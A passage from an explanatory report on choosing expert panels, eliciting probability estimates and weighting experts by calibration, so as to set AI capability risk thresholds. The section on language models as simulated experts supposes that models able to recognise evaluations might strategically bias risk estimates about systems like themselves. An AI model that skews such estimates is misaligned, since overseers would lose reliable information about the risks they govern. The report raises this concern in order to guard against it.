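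Romaniega also proves an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", in which the varied group has one member who makes one solution worse, and people can undo each other's changes. The able group always reaches the best solution, while the varied group sometimes ends in a disagreement. This does not establish that ability matters more in real groups, because Romaniega has also chosen assumptions that decide which group wins. At every sticking point, someone in the able group can still make progress, which is what Hong and Page meant by diversity. Together, the two theorems mainly show how much the answer depends on whether a weak member can make the group's solution worse.

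#### What further simulations found

The simulations are better evidence than the theorem because they don't depend on copies. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated them with groups of nine on 1,000 random problems, and the random group won 97.6% of the time.

Grim and colleagues then noticed that the best solvers on one random problem were no better than anyone else on the next. Those solvers had been lucky, whereas an expert should also do well on new questions of the same kind. To allow for expertise, they gave random values to only some of the solutions and filled in the rest along straight lines between them, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values. Skill on one problem now carried over to others. Once the random values were more than about four steps apart, the group of best performers scored slightly higher,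 for example 0.760 to 0.756 at six steps apart.

The random group won again when solvers could choose from a wider range of step sizes. It also did better when solvers made proposals simultaneously and adopted the best one, instead of taking turns. Larger groups also favoured variety. In many of the tests, a group mixing top performers and random solvers beat either kind of group, which is the best support these simulations offer for a mixed panel.

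Thompson attributed the original result to randomness rather than diversity, because groups built to be as diverse as possible did worse than the typical random group. But Thompson used Hong and Page's own measure of diversity, which compares step sizes position by position. It counts the solvers (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although they use the same three steps. When Grim and colleagues built groups to include as many different step sizes as possible, those groups clearly beat random ones. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, Singer (2019) also defends the role of diversity. The random groups in the original result probably won because they had more methods to try.

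How far any of this applies to people is uncertain. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence about when it does.

### Searching for dangers and estimating risks

In Hong and Page's model, everyone recognises a better solution as soon as somebody finds it, and the group keeps only improvements, so a weak member does no harm. A panel that estimates the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic can't filter out bad answers this way. If one member answers one in a thousand and another one in fifty thousand, nobody can check who is closer, and a bad estimate goes into the average along with the good ones. The diversity prediction theorem and the arithmetic of error correlation apply to estimates, and in both, members' accuracy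 matters as well as their variety. Page also treats the two tasks separately, and argues in *Making the Difference* that the gain in problem solving comes from combining people's tools, which can achieve more together than one at a time.

Part of setting a threshold is searching for ways a model could help an attacker, ways around its safeguards, and steps that the risk model has left out. A trick that defeats a safeguard can be tested on the spot, whoever suggested it. An institute can therefore invite a wide range of people to this stage, including some whose probability estimates it would not trust. A bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to reject it, while an overlooked route to harm would make every later estimate too low.

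Neither theorem helps decide how much risk is tolerable, because that question has no true value that an average could approximate. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* notes that models of collective problem solving also assume that people with the same evidence agree on how good each option is.

### What kind of variety to look for

Hong and Page limited their claim to differences in how people represent a problem and look for answers, which they called functional diversity. Demographic variety, such as differences in sex, age or ethnicity, improves accuracy only to the extent that it brings different information or methods. Hong and Page thought it plausible that it often does. They also cited research on work teams that found demographically varied groups often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less trust.

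Other writers have cited Hong and Page as evidence that recruiting more women would lead to more scientific discoveries. Grim and colleagues reject this inference, and say their own results on smoother problems are equally poor evidence that recruiting more women would hold science back. The solvers in these simulations are lists of three numbers, and nobody has established how such lists relate to sex or ethnicity.

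The evidence for variety of method is more direct, at least in the models, because groups with more step sizes did better when nothing else changed. Evidence from real panels suggests that a person's circumstances matter when they are a source of knowledge. In the New Jersey sewage trial, people who lived near the farm raised concerns that the experts had not expected. An institute that looked only at professional qualifications would have missed those concerns, and so would one that recruited a demographically balanced group from another state.

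Job titles can mislead in the same way. Two virologists of different ages and nationalities may have trained in the same laboratory and rely on the same three studies. A virologist who grows viruses every week and one who has studied why past weapons programmes failed may share a title, but they are less likely to make the same mistake.

### Rules for composing a panel

1. Use a wide group to list the dangers and a smaller panel to estimate them. People can belong to both, but the institute should choose the second more strictly.

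2. Choose groups by what they know and how they reach an answer. For a biological threshold, these might be virologists who work at the bench, specialists in how attackers have behaved, superforecasters who start from how often similar events have happened, and researchers who run trials of novices using AI.

3. Recruit about three people from each group, then look for another group. With the correlations used above, three people from each of five groups are worth 4.7 independent experts, more than the 4.4 from twenty people in four groups, provided that the fifth group is equally accurate. Three is also enough to keep one person's bad day from deciding what a whole field appears to think.

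4. Ask candidates which studies, data and colleagues they rely on most. People who give the same list belong in the same group, whatever their profession. So do people who plan to put the question to the same AI model before they answer.

5. Leave out a group, or give it less weight, if its errors on seed questions are much larger than the best group's. For an equal average, 1.7 times as large is the limit even if the groups' errors are unrelated, and 1.3 is safer because they seldom are.

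6. If every group was wrong in the same direction on the seed questions, don't expect more people to fix it. The money would be better spent on a source of a different kind, such as a laboratory trial or a simple extension of the trend, whose errors have less to do with what experts currently believe.

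## How to ask the panel for estimates

Even a well-chosen panel can produce unusable estimates if its members answer different questions without noticing, give ranges that are too narrow, or defer to whoever seems most senior. Elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining probability estimates from people, reduces these problems. In most versions, everyone gets the same question and evidence, answers alone, hears the others' reasons, and then answers again.

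### Writing a question with a checkable answer

Suppose an institute asks two virologists how likely it is that a new model gives novices "meaningful uplift". One says 60% and the other says 20%, so the institute records the average, 40%. But the first virologist took "meaningful" to mean that a novice's success rate rises by at least 5 percentage points, and the second took it to mean at least 20 points. They might agree about the model, both believing that a rise of at least 5 points has a 60% chance and a rise of at least 20 points has a 20% chance. In that case, 40% is not their estimate of either probability. If both had said 40% while using these different definitions, the institute would have mistaken a disagreement for consensus.

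Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, add that such wording is also hard to enforce consistently.

A better question specifies the people, the task, the time and the tools: "Out of 200 people with no laboratory training, given eight weeks, this equipment and this model with its safety filters off, how many will produce the virus?" The institute then asks the same question about 200 people without the model. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, recommend this format for trials of rare disease treatments, because doctors find it easier to picture a number of patients than an odds ratio. They warn that people will base one answer on the other, so the analyst shouldn't treat the two answers as independent.

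Even carefully drafted questions can go wrong, so an institute should try its questions on a few outsiders first and write down what it will do if the source of an answer changes or disappears. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and starfish numbers. The agencies that collect the data had checked the wording, but two questions still turned out to be ambiguous. The researchers could not score another question, about stranded turtles, because the counting method changed during the study.

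### Breaking the path to harm into steps

Few people can sensibly answer "How much damage will AI-assisted ransomware do next year?" in one go. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split such a question into four factors:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In a made-up example, 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $300,000 of damage per success, for a total of $12 million a year. If AI raised all four numbers by half, the total would rise about fivefold, to $61 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert whose four estimates are each 50% too high will overestimate the total by a factor of about five.

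The chance of success can be split again into stages, such as breaking in, spreading through the network and encrypting the files. Experts should estimate each stage assuming the attackers have completed the earlier ones. If half of all groups can complete each of two stages, a quarter will complete both when the skills are unrelated, but half will when the same groups have both skills. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI makes the second case more likely, since a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

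Experts can judge small steps more easily than a whole attack, and splitting the attack into steps shows where they disagree. But Murray and colleagues warn that too many steps can make the total less accurate. Any list of specific routes leaves some out, but an expert who judges a whole stage may allow for routes that nobody listed. If experts picture different routes, their combined answers describe no attack that could actually happen. The researchers generally stop splitting a stage when they have data on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers do it.

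### Sending everyone the same evidence

Before anyone answers, the institute should send each member the same file, containing the model's test results, past cases, what is known about safeguards, and how often the harm occurs without AI. Otherwise two members may disagree only because they read different things.

However, a common file makes members' errors more alike, and its figures can cause anchoring, where people start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. Hemming's team therefore gave past data only when the data were public and the question would have been unclear without them. For AI risks, leaving out the historical rates would probably do more harm than including them, because experts struggle to give informed estimates with nothing to start from. The institute can limit these problems by inviting members to add their own evidence and challenge the file.

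It should also check that its reviewers read the file closely. Murray's team tested one cybersecurity reviewer by secretly falsifying three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The test covered only one person, but it is very easy to repeat.

### The first private estimate

Members answer alone at first, so that nobody can defer to a senior colleague or anchor on the first number spoken aloud. The IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", asks four questions about each quantity:

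1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes first encourages people to think about how things could turn out before they commit to a number. The last question is meant to reduce overconfidence. People asked for a range with, say, an 80% chance of containing the truth tend to give one that is too narrow. Hemming and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and the analyst converted the range afterwards.

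To convert a range to 80% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80 and divides it by the stated confidence. Suppose someone's best estimate is 10%, and they are 60% confident that the true value is between 4% and 19%. The distances of 6 and 9 points become 8 and 12, so the new range is 2% to 22%. The analyst should show members their converted ranges so that they can change any that look wrong.

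This method can produce negative probabilities for rare disasters. If someone's best estimate is one in 1,000 and their lowest is one in 10,000, at 60% confidence, converting the range to 80% confidence puts the lower end below zero. An institute would do better to widen such ranges by ratios. The lowest value here is ten times smaller than the best estimate at 60% confidence, and it would be about 21.5 times smaller at 80%, or about one in 21,500.

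The four questions also don't show whether a person's "best estimate" is the value they think most likely or their median, or how likely they think the truth is to fall above their range rather than below it. Some scoring methods need this information, so an institute that plans to weight its experts by their scores may have to ask for fixed percentiles instead, such as the values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

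### Sharing reasons and answering again

Members write down their reasons along with their numbers. The facilitator then shows everyone's ranges without names and asks people at both ends to explain their thinking. The aim is to find misreadings and missing evidence, not to reach agreement. In the Great Barrier Reef study, one participant had predicted an average of 60 coral-eating starfish per two-minute survey and corrected this to 0.6 during the discussion, when the true figure was 0.14. Another had been wrong about where the reef was.

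Everyone then gives a second estimate in private, so people can change their minds without losing face, or keep an unpopular view without having to defend it. Of the 58 people who took part in both rounds, 44 changed at least one best estimate. Of those 44, 36 became more accurate overall and 8 became less accurate. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% afterwards.

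These gains may not all come from the discussion, because the study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without one. Participants also anchored on their first answers, and the typical person changed only three of 13 best estimates. Groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 people combined, so a panel need not be large. But 18 of the original 76 participants dropped out between rounds, so an institute should recruit a few spare members.

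### Choosing between Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

IDEA is a modified form of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. The main alternative is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which the experts agree on one probability distribution.

| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| How members interact | They read an anonymous summary of each other's answers | They discuss anonymous estimates, online or in person | They discuss their judgments openly, usually in person |
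| Number of rounds | Usually several, until answers settle | Two | Private judgments, then one group judgment |
| Final result | A summary of the last round | An average of the second private estimates | A distribution that the group accepts |

Delphi suits panels whose members can't meet or shouldn't know who else is taking part, as might be the case with intelligence officials. But it is slow, and a three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). Jiang's team estimates that the elicitation stage of IDEA takes two to six weeks, after two weeks to four months of preparation.

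SHELF is most useful when each expert knows a different part of the answer and the institute needs a single distribution to put into a risk model. The experts try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them, though they can keep their own opinions. This takes a skilled facilitator and a group that nobody dominates, and the agreed distribution can hide the concerns of a minority that was right to worry. Jiang and colleagues add that SHELF requires a face-to-face meeting, which is expensive when experts live far apart, although facilitators have also run it by video.

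IDEA is the best default for capability thresholds. It keeps each person's final answer, so the institute can score individuals and see how far they still disagree. It is also fast enough to repeat for new models. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, a 33-person panel on AI and national security used IDEA, scoring anonymously in both rounds and not seeking consensus, to avoid group pressure. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that the protocol did well against prediction markets in early studies.

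### Two trials on AI and cyberattacks

#### A two-hour pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used IDEA to turn test scores into risk estimates. The researchers invited twenty specialists in AI and cybersecurity to a two-hour online workshop. Seven finished it, and the researchers dropped answers from two who had misread the question.

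In the scenario, a criminal group has tricked its way into a large company's network and now has to create and install malware. The panel started from a 25% chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had supplied. They looked at five puzzles from Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each puzzle, the panel estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest one its AI model could solve.

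The experts put the criminals' chance at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve everything in the test. The second range is wide mainly because the panel's two discussion groups disagreed. One group thought that a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that puzzles are a poor test of the messy work of building real malware.

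The individual answers suggest that discussion widened this gap. For a puzzle that had taken the best human team about four hours, the first group's initial estimates were 40%, 55% and 60%, and the second group's were 32% and 35%. After talking, the first group gave 55%, 60% and 60%, while both members of the second gave 33%. The gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but an institute that splits its panel should let the groups exchange arguments before they give final estimates, or move people between groups as Renn's procedure does.

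Participants also found the wording unclear. They asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. In their later methodology, Murray and colleagues count a task as solved only if the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with every puzzle because they saw the puzzles in order of difficulty. Giving half the panel the reverse order would show how much the order affects the estimates.

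#### Fifty estimates for one kind of attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) attempted a complete risk model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. Of the 43 security experts approached, nine took part. In each of two rounds, every expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Each estimate required four numbers, so each expert gave 200 numbers per round, plus written reasons. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the rounds.

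The median expert expected the most capable model to increase the number of criminal groups from 10 to 30, and each group's yearly attempts from 200 to 400. Multiplying these medians gives a rise from 2,000 attempts a year to 12,000, not counting any change in the success rate. The experts disagreed far more about such counts than about probabilities, partly because probabilities can't exceed 100% and counts have no upper limit.

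The ranges were an unreliable guide to who was unsure. Experts tended only weakly to give wider ranges when their best estimate was far from everyone else's. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. This does not measure accuracy, because someone far from the group may still be right, but it is a reason not to rely on stated confidence alone.

The workload may have made the answers less reliable. One expert gave the same estimate at all five levels of ability, and another gave an estimate that was a third of the starting value without AI. The researchers had already reduced the work by skipping steps that attackers complete at least 85% of the time anyway. An institute could reduce it further by first finding out which factors most affect the total and asking only about those.

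Nobody can yet check these forecasts against real attacks, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. For now, the results are more useful for finding disagreements. In the ransomware model, better data on how many groups attack and how often would probably reduce the uncertainty more than another round of questions about success rates.

### Language models as panel members

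Recruiting nine experts out of 43 for one type of attack shows why researchers have looked for substitutes. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on risk modelling, who compared three sources of estimates:

- Domain specialists give the most valid answers, but few of them also understand AI well, and their time is expensive.
- Forecasters are easier to find and often well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often things happen. The participants doubted that this skill carries over to highly technical questions, such as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack.
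- Language models that play the part of experts are cheap and fast, but researchers have done little to establish how accurate they are, and officials may not trust them.

Superforecasters' forecasts came closest to the result of the laboratory trial with novices. The doubt about forecasters is reasonable, but an institute should test them rather than assume they will fail.

#### How simulated panels compare with people

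In the ransomware study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five security experts with different backgrounds. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its counts were up to 70% lower. This made its estimate of the total risk much lower, in places by more than a factor of ten.

Lorenz and Fritz simulated the whole procedure, including the mediator who summarises the first round. They used panels of five simulated experts to reproduce three human studies. On the Cybench pilot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from the more worried human group by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The table shows harder cases from the ransomware study at its highest level of AI ability and from a 2019 study of melting ice sheets.

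| Median estimate | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware groups (10 without AI) | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Yearly attempts per group (200 without AI) | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050, high warming | 120 mm | about 65 mm | about 65 mm |

Multiplying the two ransomware rows gives about 8,400 attacks a year from GPT-5.1's estimates and 157,500 from Opus 4.1's. An institute's answer could differ almost twentyfold depending on which model it asks.

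Changing the simulated expert's background matters much less. After the mediator's summary, different characters played by the same model differed by only 0.5 percentage points on average, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.4 points. Five characters played by one model are therefore worth little more than one independent expert. The models' stated ranges were also too narrow to rely on. On questions about AI test scores, where the true scores were known, the ranges contained them only 39–80% of the time, although most models' best estimates were typically off by only 4 to 6 points.

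Agreement with people doesn't prove accuracy either, since human panels have been badly wrong about AI. The comparison used 2025 models, so an institute should repeat it with current ones.

#### What the speed is good for

The simulated ransomware panel took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Opus 4.1. At that price, an institute can rerun a panel whenever there is new evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer measurements to the ice-sheet questions, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11–28%.

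Simulated panels can also reveal badly worded questions before human experts see them. The ransomware study's materials gave the average ransom as $550,000 and the share of victims who pay as 30%. When asked for the average ransom, the human experts started from $550,000, the average among victims who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims. The researchers found the cause in the models' written reasoning. After they reworded the question, all the simulated experts started close to $550,000.

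#### Whether AI should help set its own limits

The strongest objection is that AI systems would be helping to set limits on systems like themselves. Jackson and colleagues worry that as models become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, their estimates could become biased, perhaps strategically. In the ransomware study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided the simulated estimates, and its own Cybench score helped define the "current" level of AI ability for which it was estimating risk.

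Its estimates were lower than the human experts', but that is not evidence that it favoured itself, since Opus 4.1, from the same company, gave much higher figures than people did. The concern applies even if models have no motives, because a company that trains its models to sound reassuring about AI could unintentionally lower their risk estimates, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

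An institute can reduce the problem by never using a model from the company under review and asking models from several other developers. At least one should be an open-weight model that the institute runs itself, so that no company can alter it between assessments. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, predicted AI test scores about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. The institute should also report simulated estimates separately from human ones, because it could generate estimates from a thousand simulated experts in an afternoon, and these would outweigh the human estimates if the two were combined.

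## How to weight experts by their calibration

Once a panel has given its final estimates, an institute has to decide whether to weight the experts equally. The best-known alternative is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. It gives experts performance weights based on how well they answered seed questions. The name comes from classical hypothesis testing, because the analyst treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis and checks how well the data fit it.

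Panel members give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each quantity in both the seed questions and the target questions, which are the ones the institute wants answered. The analyst then calculates two scores from each member's answers to the seed questions and multiplies them to get that member's weight.

### The calibration score

The three points divide the possible answers into four ranges. If an expert's probabilities are right, in the long run 5% of the true values should fall below the 5% point, 45% between the 5% and 50% points, 45% between the 50% and 95% points, and 5% above the 95% point.

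With only a few questions, even a good expert will miss these shares through bad luck. On ten questions, such an expert should expect one true value outside the 5% and 95% points. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, calculate that the chance of three or more is 7%, and the chance of five or more is only 0.2%. The calibration score applies the same reasoning to all four ranges at once:

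1. Count how many of the N true values fell in each range, and divide by N to get the observed shares, s.
2. Compare them with the expected shares, p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), by calculating the relative information I = Σ s ln(s/p). This is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. An empty range adds nothing to the sum.
3. Multiply I by 2N. If the expert's probabilities are right and N is large, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the four shares must add up to one).
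4. Look up the chance that such an expert would get a result at least this large. That p-value is the calibration score. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose that Expert A's true values fall in the four ranges 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. Then

I = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.139 − 0.094 = 0.044

and 2 × 10 × I is 0.89, which gives a score of about 0.83. Nobody can do better on ten questions, because a perfect match would require half a true value in each outer range.

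Expert B's counts are 4, 2, 1 and 3, so

I = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) = 1.057

The statistic is 21.1 and the score is about 0.0001. Only three of the ten true values fell inside the ranges, which should have contained nine. Real experts often score this low. Of the 322 experts Colson and Cooke looked at in 33 studies, about a third scored below 0.0001 and only about 27% scored above 0.05.

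#### What the score leaves out

The score depends on which range the true value fell in, but not on how far it was from the expert's numbers. A true value just above the 95% point counts the same as one a hundred times higher.

The calibration score can also penalise a better answer. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe two experts whose answers to ten questions differed only in four medians. One expert's four medians were exactly right. The score counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it, which left 1, 6, 2 and 1 true values in the four ranges set by this expert's quantiles. This expert scored 0.39, while the other scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that differences of this size mean little, and that the score should be used only to separate roughly good experts from clearly bad ones.

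Ten questions are also too few to detect an expert who gives overly wide ranges. If the truth never falls outside those ranges, the expert's counts might be 0, 5, 5 and 0, which score 0.55. With forty questions and the same proportions, the score would drop to 0.04.

### The information score

An expert who says that between 0% and 100% of novices will succeed is certain to be right but gives no useful information. Experts therefore get a higher information score when they concentrate their probability on a small part of the possible answers.

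The analyst first finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's three points and, for a seed question, the true value, then usually extends it by 10% at each end or uses natural limits such as 0 and 100 for a percentage. An expert's score for one question is Σ p ln(p/r), where the sum runs over the expert's four ranges, p is the probability of a range, and r is the share of the interval that the range takes up. The expert's information score is the average of these scores over the seed questions.

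For example, an expert who answers 30%, 50% and 70% divides the interval from 0 to 100 into shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and scores 0.55. Narrowing the answer to 40%, 50% and 60% raises the score to about 1.15. This fits a rule of thumb in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) that halving the width of the range roughly doubles the information score.

The score depends on how the expert distributes probability within the range, as well as on the range's width. Hanea and Nane point out that 15%, 17% and 75% also scores about 1.15, although the range is three times as wide, because the expert has put 45% of the probability between 15% and 17%.

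The choice of scale matters for rare disasters. If one expert puts a yearly risk at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, a linear scale squeezes nearly all the lower estimates into a tiny part of the interval, which makes them look very informative. Cooke recommends a logarithmic scale when experts think in orders of magnitude, as most people do about the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic.

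### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cut-off. The table adds Expert C, who had counts of 1, 6, 2 and 1. The information scores are invented.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight, no cut-off | Weight, cut-off 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 53% | 53% |
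| B | 0.0001 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.02% | 0 |
| C | 0.39 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 47% | 47% |

Expert B's information score is three times Expert A's, but A still gets about 2,800 times as much weight. To match A's weight, B would need an information score of about 6,700, and the highest among the 322 experts whose scores Hanea and Nane plotted was 3.81. Calibration dominates because it varies between experts by many orders of magnitude, while information usually varies by a factor of less than three. Information matters mainly between experts with similar calibration. C's higher information score gives C almost as much weight as A, although A's calibration score is twice as high.

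In a variant called item weights, the analyst uses each expert's information score for each question instead of their average score. Experts then get less weight on questions where they give wide ranges. This suits a panel of virologists and forecasters who each know different parts of the answer, if they can tell which parts they know. Cooke reports anecdotal evidence that item weights work better for experts with more training in probability.

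#### Choosing the cut-off

The cut-off is meant to encourage honest answers. The information score has no upper limit, so without a cut-off an expert could in principle make up for very poor calibration by giving extremely narrow ranges. Cooke proved that with a cut-off, experts who want the most weight can do no better in the long run than to state what they believe. The proof requires a cut-off above zero but doesn't determine its value.

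One option is to choose the calibration cut-off using the seed questions. The analyst starts with all the experts, calculates the weighted average of their distributions, and scores that average on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then drops the expert with the worst calibration, repeats the process, and keeps the cut-off that gave the average its highest combined score. This often leaves very few experts. In 15 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, one expert received all the weight.

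The other common option is a conventional statistical cut-off, such as 0.05 or 0.01. This is the better choice for setting AI capability thresholds, because an institute that has taken care to recruit a varied panel has little reason to reduce it to one person because of ten questions. The institute should choose the cut-off before it sees any scores, so that nobody can suspect it of picking the one that favours a particular answer.

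It should also decide in advance what to do if no expert passes, which happened at the 0.05 level in about a fifth of the 33 studies. Without a plan, the least bad of several very poorly calibrated experts could get all the weight. Hanea and Nane think equal weights are much better in this case.

Experts with zero weight still affect the result, because their answers help set the interval over which the analyst spreads each expert's probability. Hanea and Nane describe an ice-sheet panel in which removing one zero-weight expert completely would have cut the weighted average's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

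#### Averaging the distributions

The analyst turns each expert's three points into a full distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each of the four ranges. The final answer is the weighted average of these distributions.

Suppose that the target question is how many of 200 novices will produce a virus with a new model's help, and that the institute wants the chance of more than 30 successes. Expert A answers 4, 15 and 40. The number 30 is three-fifths of the way from 15 to 40, so A gives a chance of 5% + 2/5 × 45% = 23%. Expert C answers 12, 20 and 30, which gives 5%. With the weights from the table, the pooled chance is

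0.53 × 23% + 0.47 × 5% = 14.5%

Expert B, who answers 60, 70 and 80, puts the chance at about 98% but has no weight. If all three experts counted equally, the pooled chance would be 42%. A panel that acts at a 20% chance would therefore act under equal weights but not under performance weights. Researchers still dispute whether performance weights make estimates more accurate.

### Writing good seed questions

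The weights are only as good as the seed questions. If the people who have to act on the result think the questions test the wrong thing, they will rightly reject the weights.

Seed questions should make experts reason from what they know to something they don't know, as the target question does, rather than test trivia. Colson and Cooke cite early research that found experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and that their answers don't predict how well they do in their own field.

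Seed questions can closely resemble the target questions, as they did in an assessment of the North American Great Lakes. Nine experts estimated how much damage ships had done there by bringing in invasive species. The 13 seed questions asked about commercial fish catches, days of sport fishing and similar quantities in 2006, for which US agencies had not yet published figures. The target questions asked about the same quantities in 2025, and what they would have been if the ships had never come. All nine experts were established specialists, but their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion.

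Researchers classify questions by whether they cover the target subject or a neighbouring one, and by whether they ask experts to predict future results or estimate existing results they have not seen. The table applies both distinctions to a target question about novices making a virus with a new model's help.

| | The answer does not exist yet | The answer exists but is unpublished |
|---|---|---|
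| Same subject | Best: "Of the 150 novices now in a trial with this model, how many will finish assembling the DNA?" | Good: "How many of the 150 novices did so in last year's unpublished trial of an older model?" |
| Neighbouring subject | Good: "What percentage of our secret virology test will the model answer correctly next month?" | Last resort: "How many orders did this DNA company's screening flag last year?" |

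Cooke initially recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions. They base this on experience rather than experiments, but the case of the expert who plays safe is a good reason to follow their advice.

Several practical rules follow from how the score works:

- Ask for quantities, not whether something will happen. The calibration score above needs three points on a continuous scale, so "Will a model help cause an epidemic next year?" can't be a seed question.
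- Avoid very small counts. If an expert expects one success in ten attempts, the only lower whole number is zero, and a 5% point of zero would imply a 5% chance of a negative count. Asking about 200 attempts mostly solves this.
- Use the same format for seed and target questions. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities vary together.
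- Leave anyone who helped write or test the questions off the panel, since they have seen the answers.
- Keep the answers out of the briefing file, and have someone supervise experts while they answer questions about existing results. If the answers don't exist yet, experts can work alone.

#### Seed questions for AI

AI is in some ways an easy field for seed questions, because developers and institutes constantly produce results that few people have seen. For a threshold on cyberattacks, an institute might ask:

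- How many of 60 unpublished hacking puzzles will the model solve in ten attempts each?
- How many hours will a hired team need to get past the model's safeguards for the first time?
- How many ransomware incidents at hospitals will the national cybersecurity agency record next quarter?
- In an unpublished trial, how many minutes did the median beginner save on this task by using the model?

Before using a question about an existing result, the institute should give it to several AI models with web access. If the models can find the answer, the panel can too. The institute should also avoid results that a panel member's employer produced, unless it has confirmed that the member has not seen them.

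The larger difficulty is that AI outcomes tend to be correlated. The calibration score treats the seed questions as independent, but a model that does unexpectedly well on one test will probably do the same on others. If all 15 seed questions were test scores for the same model, an expert who underestimated that model could have most of the true values fall above their 95% points, and would get a very low calibration score for a single mistake.

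An institute should therefore mix test scores, laboratory results and incident counts from different models. This also makes it harder for someone to earn a high weight just by expecting fast or slow progress in general.

### The ice-sheet panel

*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) used the classical model to estimate how much melting ice in Greenland and Antarctica will raise the sea. Coastal planners need this estimate, but computer models of ice sheets leave out or simplify important processes, and satellites had observed the ice for only about 25 years. An institute judging AI risks also has a short record and contested models, and it can't wait for better models before deciding.

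In 2018, 22 specialists attended two-day workshops, 13 in Washington and nine near London. They discussed the questions together but answered in private. There were 16 seed questions about glaciology. As an example, the briefing note gave a question from an earlier panel about how much ice Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost per square metre in 2009/2010. The 72 target quantities were snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea for each of three ice sheets, at four dates and under two levels of warming. The experts took about six to eight hours to answer. On the second day they saw preliminary results and could revise their answers, but few did.

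The researchers excluded one expert from each workshop who had misunderstood the definitions or the baseline. Bamber and colleagues' *Supplementary Information for Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise* lists the scores of the other 20 experts. The table shows the eight who received weight, plus the expert with the highest information score.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Weight |
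|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.399 | 1.32 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.517 | 0.95 | 28% |
| 8 | 0.147 | 1.28 | 11% |
| 12 | 0.090 | 1.68 | 9% |
| 27 | 0.090 | 1.51 | 8% |
| 9 | 0.090 | 1.41 | 7% |
| 24 | 0.036 | 1.96 | 4% |
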